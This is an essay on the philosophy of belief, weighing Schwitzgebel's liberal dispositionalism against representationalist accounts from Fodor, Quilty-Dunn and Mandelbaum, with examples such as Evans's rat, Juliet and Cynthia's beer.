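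A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he may also warn his family about it, or serve it to them. He may eat a lot of it to kill himself, or a little to make himself too ill to keep an appointment. If he thinks small daily doses would make him immune, he may take those. His belief can serve indefinitely many projects, and what he does with it depends on what he wants and what else he believes. The rat's state serves only its wish not to feel sick. Wright thinks we would have more reason to take the rat's "belief" seriously if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

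John Campbell objected that some knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, has few uses. Wright replied that the number of uses doesn't matter, because what a person does with her knowledge of the plot would change if her other beliefs and desires changed. She might use it to pass an exam or to spoil the novel for a friend.

Evans needed the contrast because some philosophers held that speakers unconsciously believe a theory of what their words mean. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "bald", which combine into 100 sentences. A speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, or 20 underlying states, one for each word. If an injury that left her unable to understand one sentence also left her unable to understand the others with the same name, that would be evidence for the 20 states. But each of these states only helps her form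 beliefs about what sentences mean, and nobody can say what else she might use it for if she wanted something different. Evans therefore called such states tacit knowledge rather than beliefs.

Stephen Stich had drawn a similar line in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978). Subdoxastic states help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One mark of them is inferential isolation, which means that they hardly combine with a person's beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist's brain uses a certain rule of grammar, and she believes that if English has this rule, Chomsky is wrong. She will not conclude that Chomsky is wrong just because her brain uses the rule, but she would conclude it at once if she read in a book that English has the rule.

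Serving many ends and combining with other beliefs usually go together, but not always. Stich writes elsewhere about a dog, Fido, who believes that his master will open the door if he scratches at it, and that he can reach a bone if the door is open. Fido may combine these beliefs to infer that scratching will get him to the bone, even if he wants little else and his beliefs serve few ends. Evans's criterion therefore allows for animals that are better candidates for belief than the rat but worse than the man.

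Both sides can use this criterion. A dispositionalist can say that the man's belief is the whole range of things he is ready to do, and a representationalist can say that one inner state makes him ready to do them all. Evans looked for inner states when he wrote about tacit knowledge. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes the account that Martin Davies developed from Evans's suggestion. On this account, a person tacitly knows a theory only if she has a separate inner element for each of its propositions, and these elements interact causally in a way that matches the logic of the theory. Many dispositionalists don't require such a definite inner structure for belief.

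### Matching a stereotype

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gives the classic description of a belief as a broad set of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, agrees with others who say so and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle has a reputation as a behaviourist, but shuddering and imagining accidents are not obviously just behaviour. Schwitzgebel therefore claims Ryle as a forerunner of his own view, though this is a little optimistic.

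*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) sorts the dispositions into behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive ones. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at an empty fridge. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states, for instance by drawing a conclusion. The *dispositional stereotype* of a belief is the cluster of dispositions, of all three kinds, that people are apt to associate with it.

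Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Similarly, stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. People can also tell which dispositions fit a belief they have never thought about. Most people have never considered believing that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but they could easily say how someone who believed it would behave when Ed offered to lend her the ball.

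How close the match must be depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is not sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Given the same state of mind, we may well say that she believes they landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we may not if we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America.

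Schwitzgebel's main example in a more recent paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. She has these dispositions only other things being equal. She may say nothing to a sensitive friend who is proud of his new pair. She may even wear plaid dungarees to put off a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts her readiness to do so as *part* of believing that they are hideous. Evans found the same flexibility in the man with the poison.

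Excuses of this kind threaten the account, because with enough of them we could say that anyone believes anything. In his earlier paper, Schwitzgebel suggests asking how far the exception is likely to spread. A man who denies having beer because a guest has a gun will behave normally again when the guest leaves. If he denies it for no such reason, he will probably depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel does not think this amounts to a rule, and he points out that scientists also rely on judgement to decide which exceptions threaten a generalisation. That is a fair defence, but two observers who disagree about what someone believes may also disagree about which excuses to accept.

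### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's account is most distinctive when someone has only some of the dispositions in a belief's stereotype. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Her spontaneous reactions do not fit what she says. On the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay surprises her more when a black student wrote it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

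Philosophers have offered very different descriptions of people like Juliet:

- Darrell Rowbottom's approach suggests that she switches back and forth between believing that the races are equally intelligent and believing that they are not.
- On Aaron Zimmerman's, she believes throughout that they are equal, and her contrary reactions come from something less than belief.
- On David Hunter's, she believes that they are unequal and wishes she did not.
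- On Brie Gertler's, she believes both.
- Tamar Gendler says that she believes they are equal but "alieves", in some more primitive way, that they are not.

Schwitzgebel thinks that all of them are looking for an answer that does not exist, because Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. She is entirely confident when she argues for equality, but her reactions to her students show no such confidence. This differs from being unsure, as someone might be about the result of an election. Once we have described how she is disposed to act, think and feel in each situation, there is nothing more to discover about what she *really* believes.

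This seems better than saying that she switches. Juliet presumably has some attitude to the question while she is doing her tax return, and it would be arbitrary to pick one of the two beliefs then. But a full description of her dispositions does not explain why they are divided. Perhaps she has picked up associations that argument cannot change, or has stored two conflicting beliefs and uses them in different circumstances. These explanations might call for different remedies. Schwitzgebel can welcome research into the cause, as long as nobody takes the result to show which belief was hers all along. A representationalist who found two stored beliefs would insist that the research had shown this.

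### Four claims about the cluster

Someone who says that belief goes with a cluster of dispositions might be making any of four claims:

- *Evidence.* If the woman is disposed to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, that is a reason to think she believes there is some.
- *Typicality.* People who believe that there is beer in the fridge usually have most of these dispositions.
- *Necessity.* Nobody could believe it without having them.
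- *Constitution.* To believe it is nothing more than to have them.

Fodor can accept the claims about evidence and typicality, because he thinks that beliefs cause the dispositions. He could even accept that certain dispositions are necessary for belief and still hold that believing consists in something else. Similarly, a whole number is even only if the next number is odd, but being even does not consist in having an odd neighbour.

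Schwitzgebel claims that dispositions constitute belief. He calls his view *liberal dispositionalism* because it includes dispositions to have experiences and thoughts as well as dispositions to behave, and he classes it as a kind of superficialism. Superficialism about belief is the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on deeper facts such as how her brain works. Superficialists disagree about which facts count as surface facts. For a behaviourist, only behaviour counts, so even a block of balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always behaved like a person who finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience, but not neurons or the details of how a mind processes information.

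To support this, he imagines an alien who sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils and exclaims in its own language. It would never buy a pair, except as a joke, and would think less of any human or alien who wore them. Its inner workings are as different from ours as they could be in a being that acts, thinks and feels in these ways. Most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

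They probably would, but perhaps nothing could have all these dispositions without some inner state that stands for dungarees. The alien would then have a representation as well as the dispositions, and we could not tell from the example which of them makes it a believer. A better test would be a creature that had the dispositions without any such state, like Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every answer in a list.

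Schwitzgebel also considers what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but different inner workings, "schmelieves" it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what they have in common. That word would be more useful than "belief" or "schmelief", and Schwitzgebel suspects that what they have in common is what we meant by "belief" all along.

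This is a good argument about everyday talk, but a psychologist who wants to know why Trina and Jordan make different mistakes when they are tired might need the narrower words. In 2002, Schwitzgebel was willing to give representational accounts some role, and said that he saw no more sense in asking what belief *really* is than in asking whether an ace is really the highest card. If he is right about that, his claim about what constitutes belief is partly a recommendation about how to use the word "belief", and someone with different purposes could reasonably reject it.

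### Is any disposition necessary?

If believing something consists in having enough of the dispositions in the cluster, nobody can believe it without having at least some of them. Many philosophers go further and pick out a particular disposition that every believer must have. According to Helton, it is widely held that a state must respond to evidence to be a belief. Others, including Timothy Williamson, Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, hold that someone who believes something must be disposed to rely on it in her reasoning.

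Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, argues that a person can believe something without being disposed to use it in reasoning. He imagines Numan, who is like an ordinary human except that separate parts of her brain handle perception, memory, speech and reasoning. Numan believes there is beer in her fridge. Surgeons then remove the part of her brain that handles reasoning. She can still remember that there is beer in the fridge, consciously judge that there is and say so when asked, and she would be surprised to find none. She can also act on the belief to get what she wants, except where this takes reasoning. Wimmer concludes that she still believes there is beer in the fridge.

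But Numan has lost the part of her brain that she would need to reason, so her disposition to reason is gone, not just masked. Nobody can be disposed to do something *as part of* an activity without being disposed to engage in the activity. For example, a swimmer who is disposed to swim as part of competing for gold must be disposed to compete. So Numan is not disposed to rely on the belief as part of reasoning.

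A defender could require only that if Numan reasons, she relies on the belief. If this conditional counts as true whenever she does not reason, a stone also meets the requirement, because it never reasons. If it means that she relies on the belief in every possible situation in which she reasons, ordinary believers fail the requirement, because any of them could have believed something else. Counting only situations in which she still holds the belief does not help, because a sleepy person may reason without the belief coming to mind.

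The remaining option is to ask what *would* happen if the believer reasoned. In Wimmer's counterexample, a person in a dreamless sleep falsely believes that Liège is in France. A tiny wizard inside her corrects her false beliefs whenever she is about to reason, so she believes it now but would not rely on it if she reasoned. The wizard works like C. B. Martin's device, which makes a live wire go dead as soon as something touches it. A defender can reply that the sleeper has the disposition, just as the wire is live, and that the wizard would remove it. But this reply no longer explains the disposition by what would happen, so it does not help with Numan.

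The case of Numan is less clear than Wimmer suggests. On Fodor's account, even going to the fridge for a beer involves an inference from what she believes to what she should do. If that counts as reasoning, Numan can do very little with her belief besides report it and be surprised. The belief would then serve hardly any projects, so it would come close to failing Evans's test. It would also be inferentially isolated, which Stich took to be a mark of states that are *not* beliefs. Wimmer could answer that Stich's states stay isolated even in someone who draws inferences from her other beliefs, while Numan's belief is isolated only because she draws no inferences at all. This difference makes it reasonable to say that she still believes there is beer in the fridge, at least if she believed it before the operation. It would be harder to say so of a creature that had never been able to reason.

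Numan is not a counterexample to this account, because Schwitzgebel already denies that any one disposition is necessary for belief. If she keeps most of the stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge, she believes it, and if she has lost much of it, she is an in-between case. Schwitzgebel does not require outward behaviour either, so he can say that Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who cannot act on their beliefs at all, are believers with an excuse. Wimmer's argument also does not challenge the claim that believers typically have these dispositions. He says it may be true in all *normal* cases that people are disposed to reason from what they believe.

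### Beliefs, desires and circular definitions

Evans's man with the poison shows why a belief needs a broad range of dispositions, but his case also raises a problem for defining belief by behaviour, because what he does depends on what he wants. Roderick Chisholm raised this objection in 1957, and Peter Geach made a similar point about belief and action. In Schwitzgebel's illustration, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in 25 minutes. He is disposed to go there to collect her only if he wants to and is not too confused about the way. A definition of his belief by his behaviour must therefore mention a desire and other beliefs. A definition of the desire would have to mention beliefs in turn, so the definitions are circular.

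Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, notes that philosophers widely regard the link between belief and desire as the most devastating objection to behaviourism. Adding "other things being equal" does not help, because guiding action together with desires is part of what it is to be a belief, not just a source of exceptions.

David Lewis showed in 1972 how to define such states together. His method resembles that of a detective who does not yet know any names. She says that X, Y and Z planned a murder, and describes what each of them did to the victim and to the others. If exactly three people fit the whole story, she has identified all of them at once. For belief and desire, a very small part of the story might go like this:

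*R*(x, y) means that x tends to result from seeing beer in the fridge, y tends to result from a long walk in the heat, and x and y together tend to cause a trip to the fridge.

The woman believes that there is beer in the fridge if and only if

∃x ∃y (*R*(x, y) and she is in x).

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the second line means that there are two states that fit the story and she is in the first of them. Neither line uses the words "belief" or "desire". A serious definition would need a much longer story that also covered her other mental states. Philosophers call a sentence of this form a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.

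Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, have used Lewis's method ever since. Behaviourists seemed unable to use it, because x and y stand for inner states. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it if they let x and y be the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. These bases can interfere with each other. For example, someone who tends to fall asleep when tired may lie awake after too much coffee, because whatever makes him alert after coffee interferes with whatever makes him sleepy when tired. A belief and a desire could interact in the same way.

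This solves the problem of circularity but creates a problem for superficialists, because the definition now requires one inner state for the belief and another for the desire. If a creature had all the woman's dispositions, but a single process produced them and no part of that process fitted x rather than y, the creature would have no beliefs on this definition. Schwitzgebel's alien might be such a creature.

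In 2002, Schwitzgebel replied more simply that he was not trying to define belief in non-mental terms, so he could mention desires and other beliefs. In his paper on superficialism, he goes further and says that Lewis's method could ideally remove all the terms for cognitive dispositions at once, leaving only behaviour and experience. To do this and remain a superficialist, he needs x and y to be states of the whole person, not of parts of her brain. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson would then object that only the underlying states cause anything.

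Schlosser does not accept behaviourism himself, partly because he thinks it cannot explain abstract intentions. A person may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how, and no particular type of behaviour goes with that intention. But she is surely disposed to *say* that she is going to move. Schlosser allows that dispositions to assert things can capture what people believe, and it is not clear why they could not also capture what people intend. His other objection is stronger. When someone silently says to herself that there is beer in the fridge, something happens that is neither a disposition nor outward behaviour, so behaviourists cannot account for it. Liberal dispositionalists can, because they count conscious experiences among the manifestations of a belief.

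### Interpretationism

Chisholm's objection does not trouble interpretationists, because they never try to work out a person's beliefs one at a time. Donald Davidson gives the example of two friends watching a boat with two masts. One of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The boat is a ketch, which has its rear mast further forward than a yawl's. If the speaker has good eyes and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch than to have mistaken the boat for a yawl. His friend has to work out what he means and what he believes at the same time. She must assume that he is mostly right and fairly consistent, since otherwise she could interpret his words in any way at all. Davidson calls this assumption charity.

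Daniel Dennett's method is similar, but it does not need a language. To predict what a creature will do, one works out what it *ought* to believe, given its surroundings and history, and what it ought to want. One then expects it to do whatever would get it those things if its beliefs were true. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer. He imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the stockbroker orders some shares. They would still miss the fact that the same order could have been placed by phone or in writing, with completely different movements and the same effect on the market. According to Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), Dennett differs from Fodor in holding that beliefs need not be inner states that help to cause behaviour.

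Schwitzgebel classes both Dennett and Davidson as superficialists, and their verdicts would often agree with his. They could agree even about Evans's rat. Dennett ascribes beliefs far more readily than Evans does, but if the rat only ever avoids the food, ascribing a belief to it predicts nothing more than ascribing a simple disposition would.

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should attribute to Juliet the most consistent beliefs the facts allow, so he has a reason to look for a single belief that fits most of what she does and to treat the rest as error. A liberal dispositionalist has no such reason, and can report that Juliet's dispositions conflict without looking for one belief that fits most of them.

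Another difference concerns experience. A woman might always talk and act as if plaid dungarees were hideous, but feel a delight at the sight of them that she would not reveal in any circumstances. An interpreter who knows only her behaviour and surroundings will say she believes they are hideous. Schwitzgebel thinks her delight counts heavily against saying so. He also doubts that anyone can coherently imagine a complete mismatch between what a person would say or do and what she thinks, so the two accounts may seldom conflict over people. They could easily conflict over a machine that behaved like a believer but had no experiences. Schwitzgebel would call it at best an in-between case of belief, and he has coined the term "belief*" for what it would have.

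## Belief as a stored representation, and cases that separate the two accounts

When a friend tells the woman, "I drank your last beer," she immediately stops being disposed to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a guest, or to feel surprised at finding none. Schwitzgebel admits that it is somewhat amazing, on his view, that one short sentence can change so many dispositions together, and says that nobody knows the mechanism. Representationalists think they roughly know it. On their account, a single stored representation guided all these responses, and the friend's remark made her discard it.

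### Why the dispositions come as a set

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum made the fullest case for this kind of explanation in 2018. They complain that Schwitzgebel never explains why a belief has the stereotype it has. They agree with Fodor that believing is a relation to a structured mental representation, and they think psychologists have to find out what that relation is by discovering the laws that govern how people form, store and change beliefs. This is a form of psychofunctionalism. Lewis defines mental states by starting from what everyone already knows about them, but psychofunctionalists expect psychology to discover things about them that people don't already know.

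In an old experiment with playing cards, people sorted faster and made fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of people's beliefs about the task. One belief contains two negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that only redescribes the result.

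As with systematicity, a dispositionalist could treat the representation as the causal basis of the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply with a dilemma. If the basis is neural, it will not explain why believers behave so predictably, because no single type of brain state corresponds to a given belief. If it is psychological, it is presumably a representation, and the dispositionalist has conceded that beliefs are representations, because we should take beliefs to be whatever explains this behavior.

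The last step needs more argument. Friendliness presumably has some psychological basis too, but few people would say that friendliness *is* that basis. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that beliefs, unlike character traits, are links in the chain of causes that leads to an action. When someone believes that P and that if P then Q, these beliefs cause her to believe that Q. Schwitzgebel counts readiness to draw such conclusions as part of believing, so he needs some account of how one belief leads to another.

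They also cite evidence that such inferences can be automatic. In a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 flashed too briefly for them to notice made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. This suggests a mechanism that is sensitive to the form of the sentence. But the participants had only just read the sentence, so the experiment does not show that a belief held for a week works the same way.

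### Two experiments on changing and forming beliefs

Much of the case rests on social psychology. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, and often relieve it by changing whichever belief is easiest to change. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, students paid $20 rated the tasks at about 0 on a scale from −5 to +5, as did students who had not lied. Those paid $1 rated them at 1.35.

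Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to a conflict between beliefs. The students paid $1 believed that they had lied for almost nothing, and also that they were good people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun, which meant they had not really lied. Since people do this without noticing, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are inner states that follow laws that are not part of common sense.

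In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed a rival explanation, that people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. A student who praised the tasks for $20 obviously did it for the money, but one who did it for $1 may conclude that he must have liked them. More recently, Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a related experiment on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after hearing that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one without being given a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free should change their minds more, because they have no excuse, but they did not. People who argued against their own opinion did move towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but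 dissonance may not be the reason.

The other body of research is about how people come to believe things. Daniel Gilbert revived Spinoza's idea that people automatically accept whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. In an experiment he published with Tafarodi and Malone in 1993, participants read reports of crimes and recommended prison sentences. They knew that the statements in red were false. Some participants read false statements that made the crime sound worse, and others read ones that made it sound less serious. Which kind they read made little difference to the sentences recommended by people who could concentrate. But people who had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving row of numbers while they read recommended about 11 years if the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about 6 if they made it sound less serious.

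Porot and Mandelbaum (2026), in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, and Cynical*, still rely on this experiment. They argue that the distracted readers believed the false statements because they used those statements as premises in deciding on a prison sentence. However, Vorms and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated an earlier experiment of Gilbert's and varied how plausible the statements were. Distracted people tended to remember plausible statements as true and implausible ones as false. If people accepted everything before they assessed it, plausibility should not have mattered.

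Even if both theories are right, they count against dispositionalism less than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suppose. The experimenters recorded what people said about dull tasks and how long a prison term they recommended, and dispositionalists can say that these people's dispositions had changed. The results would favour stored representations more clearly if a single change explained several responses. For instance, the distracted readers who later remembered a particular statement as true might be exactly the ones who had recommended longer prison terms because of it. This would resemble the evidence Evans wanted from his injured speaker, who loses her understanding of several sentences together.

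The dispositional account also helps to interpret the research on repetition that Porot and Mandelbaum cite. People who have seen the sentence "The Earth is a perfect square" several times rate it as a little truer than people who have not. Porot and Mandelbaum say that the simplest explanation of such effects is that exposure to a claim causes belief in it. But someone who gives the sentence a slightly higher rating is not surprised by photographs of a round Earth and does not act as if the Earth had corners. She has hardly any of the dispositions that go with believing the sentence, so it seems better to say that she finds it more familiar.

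### Creatures with other kinds of minds

Schwitzgebel's more general reply to arguments from psychology, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), is that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how minds are built, based on what he calls a cartoon sketch. Cognitive scientists still disagree about whether people think in something like sentences, in something like maps, or in networks that have no separate part for each belief. More importantly, a theory of belief should apply to any believer, including the alien in his example, so facts about human brains would explain only how humans have beliefs, not what belief is.

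He can also use psychologists' findings. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he says that the pattern of dispositions characteristic of a belief may be one that ordinary people recognise or one that scientists construct. If people with a cherished belief tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against it, that tendency can be part of the pattern.

Schwitzgebel sometimes concedes more than he should. He has written that he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the structure a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school. But if his argument about the alien is right, this discovery should not change his mind. It would answer his complaint that representationalists have spoken too soon, but it would not show that a creature must have the structure to have the belief.

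Porot and Mandelbaum would not accept that the alien is a believer just because it seems like one. They compare belief to gold, which people could tell apart from pyrite once they knew its atomic structure. They treat the existence of beliefs as an empirical question. If it turns out that nothing in cognitive science sufficiently resembles what people ordinarily call belief, then in their view beliefs are no more real than phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

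This position is consistent, but hard to accept. A jeweller who learns that her ring is pyrite can see what mistake she made. But if scientists announced that nobody had ever believed anything, the woman who wants her beer would still go to the fridge, expect to find it there and complain if it was gone, and her friends would have no word for her state of mind other than "belief". The comparison with gold better supports a narrower claim, that human beliefs may belong to a natural kind that an alien's do not.

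### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel's main attack is on what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, a view in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. According to his *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), it consists of four claims:

- *Presence.* In the standard case, someone who believes that P has a representation somewhere in her mind with exactly that content.
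- *Discreteness.* Apart from rare or brief exceptions, the representation is either there or not there. It is never 23 per cent there.
- *Kinematics.* Rational actions and inferences result from beliefs and desires acting on one another in virtue of their contents, or of inner features that go with those contents.
- *Specificity.* Each action results from the activation of some particular beliefs and desires, and not of others closely related to them.

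Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there is something to drink in the usual place. She could describe the beer by its brand, price, number, container, location and so on. With nine such variables and ten possible values for each, there are a billion slightly different beliefs she could have. If each belief is a stored item, then some exact number of them must have caused her to go to the fridge, whether 1, 37 or 814,406.

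Schwitzgebel thinks it is absurd to look for this fact. If someone says that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, nobody with a brain scanner should reply, "Wrong! It was because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door."

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the question can have a definite answer even if the correction is wrong. Suppose a shop's computer has a record that lists four bottles of Lucky Lager on a certain shelf. When a customer orders a beer, we can sensibly say that the computer reads that record and no other, but nobody would correct an assistant who said that it had found some beer. A representationalist can similarly say that Cynthia's brain used one particular representation, which makes many descriptions of what she believed true. He then has to give up the idea that each description picks out a separate stored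 item.

He might also say that Cynthia has a kind of map that shows the fridge, the bottles and roughly where everything is. Schwitzgebel objects that such a detailed map would not fit into working memory, so she could use only part of it, and we would have to ask which part. She also believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that her roommate loves ketchup and that the kitchen table came from Ikea. If all of this is on one map, it will end up covering her whole world and will be active in everything she thinks, so it will no longer make sense to say that she retrieves one belief and not another.

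But people often use a large map by looking at just one corner. There is a fact about where a driver looks, even if no sentence expresses exactly what she learns there. Representationalists who prefer maps can therefore answer the question about Cynthia, although they have to give up discrete, sentence-like beliefs, and perhaps Presence too.

### Tacit belief

Representationalists who hold that beliefs are stored as sentences usually reply that most of Cynthia's beliefs are tacit. Her core beliefs are those she has explicitly stored, and her tacit beliefs are those she could quickly derive from them. If she has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can derive that there are fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on. She can also derive that there is beer in the fridge, since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer and that the door is part of the fridge.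 Representationalists therefore don't have to claim that she stores infinitely many sentences.

Schwitzgebel points out that this is a large concession. Storing even 1 per cent of Cynthia's billion beliefs about the beer would take 10 million representations. So nearly all her beliefs must be tacit, and the case described as standard in Presence is very rare.

The reply may also give people too many beliefs. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But before doing the sum, most people did not believe this and were only disposed to *come* to believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that, on this reply, anyone with contradictory beliefs might count as believing everything, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

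The worry about contradictions is not serious, since a representationalist can count only what a person's own mind would derive, and nobody's mind derives everything from a contradiction. The example of 112 is harder, but dispositionalists face it too. Someone who knows the rule is disposed to say, after a moment, that 112 is not divisible by 3, so dispositionalists must also distinguish believing this from being ready to learn it. They can say that she lacks much of the rest of the stereotype, because she would hesitate first and would not be surprised to read that 112 *is* divisible by 3. They can also accept that the line between believing and being ready to learn is vague, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a belief is either in the mind or not.

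Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose finding out which beliefs are core by measuring how long people take to answer questions. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets should confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127, because she has to infer the second. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a test could separate the time spent inferring from the time spent reading and understanding the question. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that retrieving an old password may take longer than working out something new, so they predict only that inferring takes longer when everything else is equal. The test is a reasonable start for the planets example, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether Cynthia has stored "beer" or "Lucky Lager".

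Tacit belief brings the two accounts much closer together. Saying that Cynthia tacitly believes there are fewer than 100 bottles means that she is disposed to conclude this as soon as the question comes up. Representationalists who accept tacit belief are therefore dispositionalists about nearly everything she believes, though they add that these dispositions are based on a few stored representations.

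### Belief ascriptions as models

*The Nature of Belief* (2026), an Oxford University Press collection that Schwitzgebel edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong, shows the current state of the debate. It contains both his attack on representationalism and Porot and Mandelbaum's chapter, but many of the other contributors belong to neither side. David Hunter denies both that believing is a way of representing and that a belief causes what a person does, two ideas that representationalists combine. Declan Smithies treats belief as a feeling of conviction. Keshav Singh thinks that to believe something is to represent it as true by committing oneself to its truth, which would distinguish believing from supposing or imagining.

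In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026) make the proposal that bears most directly on Cynthia. They argue that ascribing a belief to someone gives a useful model of her unconscious dispositions and does not report a separate state that lasts while she thinks about other things. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, they say that the model describes the person's Worldview, which is the whole of her dispositions to think, want and feel. The Worldview is real, but it does not divide into one disposition for the beer, another for the ketchup and so on. Someone who says that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge simplifies her Worldview, much as an astronomer simplifies a planet by treating it as a single point.

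This explains why nobody needs to decide which of the billion beliefs made Cynthia go to the fridge. Two models of the same thing can both be good, and here "She believes there is beer in the fridge" suits some purposes while "She believes there is Lucky Lager in the door" suits others. Schwitzgebel similarly compares ascribing a belief to sketching the outline of a complicated figure. But he holds that Cynthia really has the belief if her dispositions fit the outline well enough, whereas on Crane and Farkas's view the neat, separate belief belongs to the model.

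A useful simplification might also be plainly true. An astronomer who treats a planet as a point knows that she is saying something false, but when a guest says that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge, it is hard to find anything false in what he says. He leaves out a great deal, but so does someone who says that the planet is round. The idea of a model suits Juliet better, since either simple description of what she believes about race would be wrong about some of her reactions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that she has stored contrary beliefs in separate places. If researchers could show that her mind has such stores, they would have explained something that the model leaves out.

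### People who never show what they believe

Ordinary believers have the dispositions and, presumably, some underlying representation, so philosophers have invented creatures that seem to have one without the other.

In 1965, Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as badly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who will not even admit to being in pain, though each may think to himself that the pain is unbearable. Putnam concluded that being in pain cannot be a disposition to behave in certain ways, even a disposition to do so only normally or probably.

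A belief could be hidden in the same way. Suppose that everyone in a village believes the king is a coward, but thinks that showing this belief would be the worst possible disgrace. They praise him, march behind him and never look doubtful. Representationalists can easily account for this case by saying that each villager has a representation of the king as a coward, and that her desire to avoid disgrace keeps it from affecting what she does.

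A behaviourist has to say either that the villagers do not believe the king is a coward or that their dispositions are masked. Schwitzgebel, who is not a behaviourist, defends the second answer with an example. On an imaginary planet, people guard their only pool of water with devices that stop anything from dissolving in it. Sugar on that planet is still soluble. Similarly, the villagers are still disposed to call the king a coward, but their fear of disgrace prevents them.

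The comparison is imperfect because the devices are separate from the sugar, while the fear is part of the villager. One could say that a person with such a fear is not disposed to criticise the king. But the fear is general. If she stopped caring about disgrace, she would reveal this belief and many others, which is a reason to regard the fear as interfering with her dispositions.

A liberal dispositionalist need not win this argument, because the villager has many other dispositions that nothing interferes with. She thinks to herself that the king will run away, is not surprised when he does, and quietly concludes that the battle is lost. (Schwitzgebel does not give a dispositional account of pain, so he need not say the same about Putnam's own case.) The case therefore counts against behaviourism, but it does not separate Schwitzgebel's account from representationalism.

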